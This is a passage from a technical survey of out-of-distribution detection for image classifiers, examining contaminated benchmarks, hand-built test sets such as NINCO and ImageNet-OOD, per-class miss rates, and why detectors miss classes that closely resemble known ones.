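Contamination penalises a classifier for recognising known objects, so it does not lower every score equally. One test image shows a flying fox, a new class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer (ViT) recognised the oranges confidently enough for the image to be accepted, which counted as a miss. The weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector flagged the image, and this counted as a success.

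Known objects in the test sets greatly inflate measured error rates. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images containing them from the Species sample and tested detectors on a ViT first trained on ImageNet-21K. The miss rate at 95% acceptance fell from 66.2% to 40.7% for MSP and from 49.5% to 16.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses on Species were images that contained a known object.

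Cleaning also widened the differences between detectors. The Mahalanobis distance gained 33 points on Species, compared with 26 for MSP, and 26 points on Places, compared with 20 for MSP. A contaminated test set can thus hide progress, which may be one reason detectors differ so little on SSB-hard.

### How low the ceiling on SSB-hard is

Suppose that a perfect detector ranks every truly novel image above every ID image, and that it scores the contaminated images in SSB-hard just like ordinary ID images. Compared with a random ID image, a truly novel image then always gets the higher novelty score, and a contaminated one does so half the time:

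AUROC = 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 79.2%

In Shin and Kim's rerun with a ResNet-50, which matches the near-OOD averages of Zhang and colleagues, MSP's AUROC was 72.1% on SSB-hard and 80.0% on NINCO, and ASH's was 72.9% and 83.5%. By the arithmetic above, both detectors are within about seven points of what a perfect detector would score on SSB-hard. The same arithmetic implies that MSP's AUROC on the truly novel images would be 87.8%, so they would be about as easy for it to detect as the images in iNaturalist, a far-OOD set on which it scored 88.4%.

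That conclusion holds only if detectors score contaminated images like ordinary ID images, and current detectors don't. The same arithmetic gives Textures a ceiling of 87.2%, yet ASH scores 96.9% on it. ASH must be flagging many of the images that contain known objects as novel, perhaps because the network doesn't readily recognize a zebra from a close-up of its stripes. Those flags are mistakes, since the images show known classes, but the benchmark counts them as correct, which raises ASH's score.

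The Species figures support the same conclusion. They imply that MSP accepted about 85% of the contaminated images and the Mahalanobis distance about 75%, compared with 95% of ordinary ID images. In the toy model with normally distributed scores, an acceptance rate of 85% corresponds to an AUROC of about 66% between contaminated and ordinary ID images. Assuming 66% instead of 50% for SSB-hard raises the ceiling to 86% and lowers MSP's AUROC on the truly novel images to about 76%, below its score on NINCO. This correction is rough because it applies a rate from one network and dataset to another, but it shows how sensitive the estimate is to this assumption.

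So a detector that recognises every known object, however small or partly hidden, can score at most 79.2% on the full set. A higher score would be suspicious. Rozumnyi and colleagues reported 92.7% for SSB-hard, which is possible on uncleaned images only if the detector also ranks most of the contaminated ones as novel. Their backbone had learned ImageNet-21K's labels, so it may well have treated a rainbow lorikeet as something other than a lorikeet.

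The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much contamination could contribute to the near/far gap. On average, 20.8% of the images are contaminated in the two near sets and 11.0% in the three far sets. A perfect detector that scored contaminated images like ordinary ID images would have an AUROC of 89.6% on the near sets and 94.5% on the far sets, a gap of 4.9 points from contamination alone. The measured gap with a ResNet-50 is 9.2 points for MSP and 17.6 for ASH.

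### Miss rates on the cleaned images

A more direct approach is to test detectors only on images that have been inspected and found to contain no known objects, which requires no assumption about the other images. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this for many networks. The table shows miss rates for a ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K, with thresholds set to accept 95% of known images. The NINCO figures are averages over that dataset's classes.

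| Detector | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Textures | NINCO | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 45.7% | 54.1% | 54.2% | 69.5% | 78.4% |
| Energy | 34.2% | 42.4% | 41.3% | 68.1% | 82.7% |
| ViM | 38.9% | 49.2% | 46.9% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.9% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 60.0% | 63.9% |

Each of these detectors still misses more images on either near set than on any far set, and SSB-hard is still the hardest for all four. The cleaned SSB-hard sample has only about 200 images, so its figures could be off by around six points, but the differences from the far sets are much larger.

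Much of the gap in progress between the far and near sets also remains. Compared with MSP, the energy score lowers the miss rate by about 12 points on each far set, by one point on NINCO and not at all on SSB-hard. ViM's gains disappear on the near sets too. The Mahalanobis distance is an exception. It improves on MSP by 9.5 points on NINCO and 14.5 on SSB-hard, although it gains more on the far sets (15 to 31 points). Contamination may have hidden some of its improvement on SSB-hard in the standard results.

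### Two test sets built by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to replace the contaminated sets. Its 5,879 images cover 64 classes, 35 of which come from Species. The rest come from collections of food, scenes and household objects, and from websites such as Flickr.

The team checked each candidate class against WordNet's definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia, and accepted it only if it fell outside every keyword of every ImageNet-1K class. They rejected the Sumatran orangutan because one keyword for the known class is "orangutan", although another names only the Bornean species. They accepted the northern elephant seal because it lacks external ears and so is not a sea lion, which is a known class.

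They then looked at every image. Nobody can keep a thousand classes in mind, so the screen also showed the five classes that a ViT ranked as most likely. The team removed an image if a known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the new class was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. They did this themselves instead of hiring annotators so that they could research doubtful cases.

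NINCO is cleaner than SSB-hard, but its classes are not a random sample of everything a classifier might meet. Its creators chose them to be varied and difficult, and they point out that such a random sample is impossible. Results on NINCO can therefore show that a detector has trouble with certain new classes, but not how often such classes will turn up.

It also leaves open how much detectors rely on the source of a picture. Most of its images come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from the training images in style as well as content. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove this difference by taking all their novel images from ImageNet-21K, whose makers had collected them in the same way as the training images. (The lead author is not the Yang of OpenOOD.) Their set has 31,807 images from 637 classes, and they built it as follows:

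1. They removed all ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-21K, along with every class above or below one of them in WordNet.
2. They removed the classes that WordNet files under "organism", because its treatment of living things is inconsistent. "Herbivore", for example, is not above "cattle" in the tree.
3. They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably regard as variants of a known one. If a classifier has learned only dogs and vehicles, it may in effect be separating animals from vehicles, and it is then debatable whether a cat is new.
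4. They compared the remaining candidates with their closest relatives among the training classes, 13,831 pairs in all, and kept those that a person could tell apart. "Aqualung" had to go because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver, which is a training class.
5. They checked the 1,000 images that most resembled ImageNet's validation images, and removed those they could not distinguish from a known class.

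The second and third steps make the labels more reliable, but they remove many of the closest neighbours of the training classes. ImageNet-OOD therefore includes moderately near classes, such as toaster ovens, bread knives and bowler hats, but leaves out closer ones, such as fur seals.

ImageNet-OOD probably also contains some incidental contamination. The selection took 20 hours. The final review took six, which is less than a second per image if it covered all of them. The classes include chin rests, ski bindings and volleyball nets, and photographs of these will often show a violin, a ski or a volleyball, all of which are ImageNet-1K classes. Such photographs would be ID under NINCO's rule.

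### Newer detectors lose their lead

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K, comparing results on ImageNet-OOD and OpenImage-O. The table shows the average AUROC for new classes. ASH-B is a variant of ASH that sets all the feature values left after pruning to the same size. Max-Cosine uses only the angle between the feature vector and a class's weight vector.

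| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM only equals MSP and ASH-B is slightly behind it. Max-Cosine has the largest lead over MSP there, at 0.9 points, and three detectors fall far below MSP. The detectors' settings came from their original papers, so some of the very low scores, such as ReAct's, may partly reflect settings that suit other networks.

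Cleaning can't explain most of this change, because only 4.9% of the OpenImage-O images were contaminated. The two sets differ mainly in the source of their images and in their classes, and Yang and colleagues attribute the lost lead to the source. Many of the images that ViM scored as much more novel than MSP did resembled textures. The corresponding images for ASH-B often contained text or looked like it. Both kinds of image seem to be more common in OpenImage-O, so a detector can do well there by flagging unusual kinds of picture, regardless of the object shown.

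This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the classes changed too. Yang and colleagues chose immediate relatives of the training classes for ImageNet-OOD, so its classes are probably nearer to the training data than those in OpenImage-O, and that alone could reduce the newer detectors' lead. NINCO offers a partial check, since its classes are near but most of its images come from outside ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, ASH's lead over MSP is larger on NINCO than on SSB-hard, whose images come from ImageNet-21K. This fits the idea that part of the lead depends on the image source, though contamination also reduces the lead on SSB-hard.

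The result also applies only to the kind of network tested. Yang and colleagues found that newer detectors had almost no advantage on clean near-OOD images when used with convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The advantage can be large with other networks. Using a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that MSP missed an average of 51.9% of NINCO images, while the Mahalanobis distance missed 27.5%.

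### A training class used as the novel class

Contamination normally pulls an AUROC towards 50%, but a different error can push it well below that. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 32.6% for a detector tested on Tobacco, a benchmark of document types. The detector switches off different parts of the network, records how the output changes, and compares the pattern with those of the training documents. In about two-thirds of pairs of one supposedly novel document and one in-distribution document, it rated the supposedly novel one as more familiar.

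The network had been trained on memos, the supposedly novel class. Memos were also among the familiar documents used to fit the detector. Someone building a difficult near-OOD test could easily make this mistake by picking a class that resembles the others and relabelling it as novel without removing it from the training data. When Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the detector's AUROC on them rose to 91.1%. The AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 55.5% to 93.7%, and that of nearest neighbours from 63.4% to 92.4%.

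Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Balachandran also proposed a test for leaks that takes less. A linear classifier trained with the labels separated the memos from the other documents perfectly, while detectors without the labels did badly. The test raises an alarm if the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the best detector without labels scores below 65%. In image experiments with deliberate leaks, it caught 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

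Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairings of a trained network with a novel dataset. The networks were ResNet-50s and ViTs trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the audit did not include test sets on the scale of ImageNet. The test flagged only one pairing, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the novel set. That was a false alarm, raised because the two datasets are hard to tell apart. This kind of leak therefore doesn't explain the low near-OOD scores on the usual CIFAR benchmarks.

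The test detects only training data used as novel data, and it can miss contamination in the test images. It did not detect the overlap in STL-10, a set of small photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. If a detector scored the pictures of those nine classes like CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC could not exceed about 55%. The better of two standard detectors reached 77% with one type of network and 80% with the other, so it must have flagged many pictures of familiar classes as novel because they looked different from CIFAR-10 images.

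## Which new classes are missed

"Near" and "far" are regions of a continuous scale, and each group contains classes of very different difficulty. NINCO, for example, includes fur seals, which look much like a known class, and pitcher plants, which resemble hardly anything on ImageNet's list. To see how detection changes along the scale, researchers need a measure of closeness that doesn't come from the detectors under test. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues pointed out that the field lacked one in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), and distinguished closeness in appearance from closeness in meaning.

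### Closeness by name and by attribute

*Open-Set Recognition* introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which divides new classes into easy and hard before any detector runs. For ImageNet, the distance between two classes is the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree, and a new class's distance from the training data is the sum of its distances to all 1,000 known classes. The benchmark uses this sum to select 1,000 distant classes from ImageNet-21K as easy and 1,000 close ones as hard. OpenOOD's SSB-hard dataset comes from the hard group.

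Summing a new class's distances to all the known classes can hide how close it is to one of them. Suppose one new class is two steps from a single known class and 14 steps from the other 999, for a total of 13,988. Another is ten steps from every known class, for a total of 10,000. The benchmark would rate the second class as harder, although only the first is closely related to a known class.

For birds, the benchmark uses a measure that avoids this problem. Its photographs come from a collection that covers 200 species and is labelled for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The benchmark lists how often each attribute appears in a species' photographs, and measures the similarity of two species by how much their lists overlap. A new species counts as hard if it closely resembles at least one of the 100 known species.

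For aircraft, the labels form a hierarchy of manufacturer, family and variant. A new variant is easy to detect if its manufacturer is unfamiliar and hardest to detect if it belongs to a known family. For example, an Airbus A330-300 would be among the hardest if the classifier had learned the A330-200. A similar scheme for cars uses make, model, body type and year, but the team warns that these names may not reflect how similar two cars look.

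The table shows the AUROC of the maximum-logit score with a ResNet-50. The hard groups for birds and aircraft also include classes of medium difficulty.

| Known classes | What makes a new class hard | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | Shares many attributes with a known species | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| 50 aircraft variants | Shares a manufacturer or family with a known variant | 90.7% | 82.3% |
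| 1,000 ImageNet classes | Has a small total distance in WordNet | 78.7% | 72.8% |

The drop is eight or nine points for birds and aircraft, and six for ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is hard to interpret because 53% of the images in the easy group are contaminated, compared with 42% in the other group.

Merging the medium and hard birds also hides part of the decline. In the benchmark's separate results for each grade, average precision falls from 67% for easy species to 58% for medium and 47% for hard ones. Average precision is the share of flagged images that are truly new, averaged over thresholds, and guessing would give about 25% here.

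The number of new classes affects detection much less than which classes they are. Increasing the number of randomly drawn new ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

### Closeness in another network's features

Attributes and hierarchies can be used only where someone has recorded them. A more general approach is to compare images using the features of a separate, already trained network. Mukhoti and colleagues measured how close two images are in appearance by running both through such a network and adding up the squared differences between their features at several layers.

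To measure closeness in meaning, they used a group of classifiers trained on the known classes, and counted an image as showing something new if the classifiers disagreed about it. They then used both measures to train an image generator to produce pictures that looked like the training data but made the classifiers disagree. Detectors that did very well on standard tests did consistently worse on these pictures.

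However, the measure of meaning isn't independent of detection, because disagreement between classifiers is itself a novelty score. If every classifier in the group confidently labelled a photograph of a fur seal as a sea lion, the photograph would count as familiar. The method could therefore leave out some of the near-OOD images that detectors are most likely to miss.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a finer scale. Their subtitle refers to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They argue that OOD detection has the same problem, since no exact amount of difference makes an image novel. Instead of drawing a line, they measured the amount of difference, using CLIP's features:

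1. They learned a transformation that splits CLIP's feature vector into two halves, using short descriptions of pictures. The first half had to change more when a description named a different object than when it named a different style, and the second half had to do the reverse.
2. They applied the same transformation to images, since CLIP gives a picture and its description similar features.
3. For each of 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, they measured the distance to the tenth-closest ImageNet-1K image, separately in each half.
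4. They divided each distance into eight levels, which gave 64 combinations of semantic and covariate shift.

The split works fairly well. The semantic half alone assigns 67% of ImageNet's test images to the right class, compared with 70% for the whole vector and 7% for the covariate half. Images at the lowest semantic levels show things like subspecies of known animals, while those at the highest show things like gaskets.

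Long and colleagues then tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50. The AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the lowest semantic level to the highest. The exceptions they name are GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, and RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the features before computing a score.

The table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to each detector's results, the corresponding total rise over seven steps, and the average AUROC on the whole image collection. Of the detectors in the table, ODIN slightly perturbs the image and softens the softmax, and DICE uses only the most important weights in the final layer.

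| Detector | Points per semantic level | Implied total rise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 6.64 | 46 | 65.4% |
| MSP | 5.59 | 39 | 68.0% |
| ASH | 5.56 | 39 | 72.3% |
| ODIN | 5.26 | 37 | 74.1% |
| DICE | 4.52 | 32 | 69.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | 25 | 52.3% |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 9 | 70.1% |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 6 | 57.3% |

The Mahalanobis distance also has a noticeably flatter slope than most detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector may have the steepest slope partly because the scale is itself a nearest-neighbour distance, computed in a different network.

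Neither exception does well at every level, so their flat slopes are not good news. RankFeat is only slightly better than guessing on average. GradNorm's average is similar to MSP's, so its flat slope implies that it does better than MSP on the closest classes. That advantage may have little to do with recognising new classes, though. GradNorm tends to flag images for which the classifier spreads its probability evenly, and Long and colleagues suggest that photographs with several objects often cause this. GradNorm did much worse on computer-generated images, which mostly show a single object.

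Covariate shift mattered less than semantic shift. On the photographs, MSP lost about two points of AUROC per covariate level, and most other detectors also did slightly worse as the appearance of the new classes differed more from ImageNet's. On generated images with more extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, several detectors instead did better as the style became more unusual.

The steepness of these slopes is uncertain for two reasons. Some images at the lowest semantic levels show known classes under another name, such as "African bush elephant" for "African elephant", so a detector should accept them. Novel objects in ImageNet-21K also tend to appear in unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Of the images at the lowest covariate level, 472,201 are at the lowest semantic level and only 898 are at the highest.

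The generated images avoid this imbalance, with 5,000 for each combination of levels. MSP's slope is 2.33 points per level on these images, compared with 5.59 on the photographs, and the slope for nearest neighbours is 3.30 compared with 6.64. Long and colleagues think the slopes are smaller because detectors can partly tell generated images from photographs, which makes even the closest classes easier to flag. Detection still improves with semantic distance on both sets, but the 40-point rise applies only to the photographs.

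### Miss rates for individual classes

Even a fine scale averages over many classes at each level, but Bitterwolf and colleagues also report the miss rate at 95% acceptance for each of NINCO's 64 classes, which have up to 176 images each. Their best detector was the Mahalanobis distance on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table compares it with MSP on the same network and with the Mahalanobis distance on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with the same pretraining.

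| New class | Often taken for | ViT, Mahalanobis | ViT, MSP | ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Cat-faced spider | barn spider | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Donut | bagel | 84% | 81% | 77% |
| Chicken quesadilla | burrito | 73% | 86% | 83% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 69% | 67% | 75% |

How hard a new class is for people to recognize is a poor guide to whether a detector will miss it. Most people would struggle with the seal and the spider, but few would mistake a donut for a bagel or a quesadilla for a burrito.

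All three detectors miss most images of these five classes, whose closest known class is easy to name. For other classes, the miss rate depends much more on the network. With the Mahalanobis distance, the ViT misses 8% of long-tailed silverfish and no gramophones, while ConvNeXt misses 92% of the silverfish and 88% of the gramophones.

The fur seal photographs contain enough information to distinguish fur seals from sea lions. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, labels 92% of them as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. The ViT in the table was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K before its final training on the 1,000 classes, yet the detector built on it still accepts 98% of the fur seals. Learning a class during pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it later. Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared ViTs with and without this pretraining,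 and found that it helped about as much on NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K as on those that don't.

Few classes are close to the best detector's average miss rate of 27.5%. The median is about 15%, with 29 classes below 10% and 17 above 50%. Those 17 classes account for roughly 70% of the average. They include marbled newts and glasses of milk (both 82%), high heels (80%) and Lumholtz's tree-kangaroos (79%). The detector misses no California pitcher plants and only 3% of French fries.

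The average would predict the miss rate in practice only if the 64 classes appeared equally often. If four in five novel images showed fur seals and the rest showed pitcher plants, the same detector would miss 78% of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the results for every class, so readers can look up those relevant to their application.

An average can also improve while some of the hardest classes get worse. On the same ViT, replacing MSP with the maximum logit lowers the average miss rate from 51.9% to 37.8%. Detection improves greatly for some classes that MSP mostly misses, but for others the maximum logit misses even more images:

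| New class | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Redbreast sunfish | 76% | 12% |
| Shuttlecock | 58% | 4% |
| Marbled newt | 90% | 94% |
| Chicken quesadilla | 86% | 95% |
| Two-toed amphiuma (a salamander) | 76% | 91% |
| Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo | 68% | 88% |

The Mahalanobis distance improves on MSP for most classes, but not all. It lowers the miss rate for Windsor chairs from 97% to 16% but raises the rate for high heels from 46% to 80%. A team that chooses a detector by its average miss rate could therefore pick one that is worse for the objects the team expects to encounter.

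### New class or new variety

Accepting an image is a mistake only if the image is novel, which is debatable for some classes. For example, a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles might be shown a cat. Benchmarks count the cat as OOD, but if the classifier in effect separates animals from vehicles, the cat is a new variety within its animal class. The training images fit both interpretations, so they can't determine whether the cat is novel.

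*Open-Set Recognition* gives a similar example with a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats. A poodle and a Sphynx cat are both novel if the classes are breeds, but neither is novel if the classes are dogs and cats. The paper argues that benchmarks with few, very different training classes are ill-posed for this reason. It included birds, aircraft and cars partly to avoid the problem, since training on 100 bird species gives a classifier plenty of evidence that the classes are distinguished by species.

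Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that a system's purpose determines which differences matter. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that names objects should recognise it as a bed. They also argue that a classifier whose only classes are lion and tiger should assign a probability of 50% to each when shown a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tigress.

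Fine distinctions matter in some of the applications they list. In cataloguing wildlife, for example, an undiscovered species may closely resemble a known one. They therefore recommend tests that hold out one class at a time from a group of similar ones, such as 12 kinds of hound or six kinds of spider.

Training labels also affect which differences a detector can pick up. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with ImageNet's dogs in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*. They trained one ResNet-50 to tell 100 breeds apart, and another with those breeds merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 non-dog classes. They then tested how well each network separated new photographs of the 100 familiar breeds from photographs of 26 unseen ones. The table shows the AUROC.

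| Detector | Breeds merged | Breeds separate |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Energy | 52.2% | 76.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.3% | 75.4% |
| GradNorm | 50.1% | 58.9% |

With the breeds merged, every detector in the table performs close to chance. The two networks differed in their training images as well as their labels, since one was trained only on dogs and the other also on 99 unrelated classes. In another experiment, the team trained two networks on the same pictures of 300 kinds of object in five styles, one to classify the object and the other to classify the style. On new kinds of object in the same five styles, MSP's AUROC was 75.1% with the first network and 51.4% with the second. Two repeats with other combinations of objects and styles gave nearly the same result.

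Long and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should count a difference as novel only if the training labels distinguish that kind of difference. An unseen dog breed would then be a fair test for an ImageNet classifier, which has learned over a hundred breeds, but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a single class for dogs.

This advice is sensible for comparing detectors, because a test on which they all perform at chance cannot rank them. But it would be too lenient as a general definition of novelty. The cat could count as familiar just because the training labels did not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, even though the label "dog" would still be wrong.

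The label "dog" is correct for an unseen breed of dog, but not for a cat. The harm from mislabeling the cat depends on how the system uses the label. A car that brakes for anything it classifies as a dog will also brake for the cat. An animal shelter that used the same classifier for its records would register the cat as a dog, with no warning from the detector.

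## Why resembling classes get ordinary scores

A photograph of a fur seal can get an ordinary novelty score because the network gives it the same features as a sea lion, because the score barely depends on the features that differ, or because the score measures something other than novelty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate each cause and estimate how much error comes from the features and how much from the score. They also presented the work as a conference position paper, *Position* (2025). They conclude that using ordinary classifiers to detect OOD images is "fundamentally flawed", a broader claim than their experiments support.

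### Features that training never produced

A classifier learns features that reduce its errors on the training classes. If a difference between two animals doesn't help reduce those errors, training doesn't reward the network for representing it.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of the test images correctly, but it could do this without learning what distinguishes cats from other furry animals. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. In the toy model with normally distributed scores, that corresponds to missing about 93% of the dogs.

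*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) traces the mechanism to the training loss. Cross-entropy gives the network no incentive to preserve features that are the same in every training class, such as the look of an X-ray when all the training images are X-rays. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a stronger result for an idealised learner that keeps only the information it needs to predict the labels. After training on a single kind of image, it has discarded everything that identifies that kind. Even handwritten digits, which look nothing like a medical scan, can then pass as familiar. Real networks may keep some of this information because training doesn't remove everything that is useless, and the paper also analyses cases where the information is only partly lost.

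*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a related pattern called neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge on the class mean late in training and the means spread out evenly. Evenly spread means for three classes lie in a plane, and nothing in training encourages a separate direction for dogs outside it. The paper also found that a loss term that forces each class into a tighter cluster made OOD detection worse. However, its best method scaled the feature vectors to a fixed length, which is known to cause earlier collapse, so tight clusters are not always harmful.

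Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) argue in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* that detectors miss similar classes because networks tend to rely on whatever local detail is easiest to learn, even when the image contains better evidence. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on auks, a family of seabirds, is shown a penguin. If black-and-white plumage is enough to tell auks from the other training classes, the network may learn little else about them, so a penguin, which has the same plumage, may get an ordinary score.

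Something similar seems to happen on ImageNet. Shin and Kim report that near-OOD images activate the feature directions most characteristic of their predicted class about as much as ID images do, while far-OOD images mostly don't activate them.

### Useful features lost among irrelevant ones

A distance score can miss a new class even if the network represents the difference between it and the known classes. The Mahalanobis distance counts deviations in every direction of feature space, relevant or not. Suppose a new class differs from the nearest known class by three standard deviations in one direction and varies as that class does in all the others. Each additional direction adds random variation to the score but no information about novelty. The table shows the AUROC for independent, normally distributed features.

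| Directions included in the distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 32 | 76% |
| 256 | 61% |
| 2,048 (as in ResNet-50) | 54% |

Li and colleagues measured this effect in real networks by restricting the Mahalanobis distance to fewer directions. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the pooled ID and OOD features varied most, then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average over four ImageNet networks. PCA selects directions by variance rather than by how well they separate ID from OOD features, so a better selection might raise the AUROC further.

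A real detector cannot make this selection because doing so requires OOD images, and the best directions depend on which images those are. With a ViT-S/16, the top 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance are also designed to discount unhelpful directions, using only the training images. On ImageNet-OOD with transformers, they did about as well as the plain Mahalanobis distance or worse.

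Li and colleagues conclude that the relevant directions are very hard to identify without OOD data. That seems true of identifying all of them, but Shin and Kim recover part of the near-OOD signal using directions chosen from ID images alone.

The leaked memos in Balachandran's document benchmark are an extreme example of the same problem. The features contained the difference, but the Mahalanobis distance hardly reflected it.

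### Confidence about the wrong thing

Scores based on logits depend on the same features, so they also fail when the features of two classes overlap. They have a further problem, which is clearest when the probability of a label is split into two factors:

P(sea lion | image) = P(known class | image) × P(sea lion | image, known class)

Every training image belongs to a known class, so the softmax learns to estimate only the second factor, the probability of each class given that the image shows a known one. For a fur seal, the first factor, the probability that the image shows a known class at all, should be close to zero. But the second can be close to one for sea lion, which would be an excellent guess if the picture had to show one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. High confidence in sea lion is therefore a correct estimate of the second factor.

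In a small example from Li and colleagues, LeNet-5, an early convolutional network trained to tell cars from trucks, confidently classified dogs as trucks. Its confidence scores for dogs had almost the same distribution as those for real trucks. A class that most people would say looks unlike the training data can therefore be close to it in the network's features.

A classifier can also be uncertain about a familiar image. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out ImageNet images to which several labels apply. Logit scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 60%.

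Novel images often got high confidence in tests of 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, maximum softmax probability (MSP) missed 66.5% of the OOD images on average, and 77% of ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50. Every logit score tested did about as well as guessing on the "striped" class in Textures, but this is weaker evidence because those images often show zebras, which a detector should accept.

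One possible remedy is to use Bayesian methods or ensembles, which estimate uncertainty about the classifier's weights given limited training data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as in-distribution data accumulate, although novel classes remain just as possible. They trained a linear layer on ResNet-18 features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the range of plausible weights. As the training set grew, the range narrowed and detection got worse, until it was almost the same as with a single ordinary classifier.

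This argument is convincing for a linear layer, because enough data will determine its few weights. A deep network can have many sets of weights that produce the same outputs on the training images but different outputs elsewhere, and more in-distribution data won't necessarily remove those differences.

Combining confidence with distance doesn't reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues put maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the Mahalanobis distance on the same scale and added them. The sum improved detection on Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

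### The oracle experiment

To estimate how much of the error comes from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained a detector on examples labelled as ID or OOD, which real detectors don't have. They used two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet-1K, and the three OOD sets above. For each pair of model and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, on the labelled features and tested it on held-out features. The oracle learns the weighted sum of features that best separates the two groups, so its AUROC estimates how well any linear classifier could separate them using those features.

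They then divided the error of the Mahalanobis distance, meaning 100% minus its AUROC, into three parts:

- **Indistinguishable features:** 100% minus the oracle's AUROC.
- **Irrelevant features:** the AUROC gained by keeping only the best set of PCA directions.
- **Other error:** whatever remains.

Suppose the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 75%, the restricted version had 87%, and the oracle had 90%. Of the 25 points of error, 10 would come from indistinguishable features, 12 from irrelevant ones, and 3 from other causes.

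In the experiment, even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID images from the harder OOD sets. But irrelevant features caused a large share of the error, more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, they accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from not knowing which features are relevant, and a detector could do considerably better with the same network.

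The part of the error due to indistinguishable features shrank only slowly as networks got larger. It was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD for ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on web-scale data. A 5% error corresponds to an AUROC of 95%, which in the toy model means missing about 25% of novel inputs when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones.

Long and colleagues independently proposed almost the same test, which trains a linear classifier on a small sample of ID and OOD features. They use it to judge benchmarks. If the classifier separates the two groups too easily, the benchmark is probably too simple to be useful for developing detectors.

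*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, uses such classifiers to decide whether poor detection is due to the network or the detectors. It attributes poor detection to the network if the linear classifier's AUROC is below 55%, and to the detectors if the classifier reaches 55% and beats the average of 15 detectors by at least five points. Neither of the two tasks attributed to the detectors still qualified under a stricter definition of that lead, which doesn't affect the verdict on the network.

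### Whether the error is irreducible

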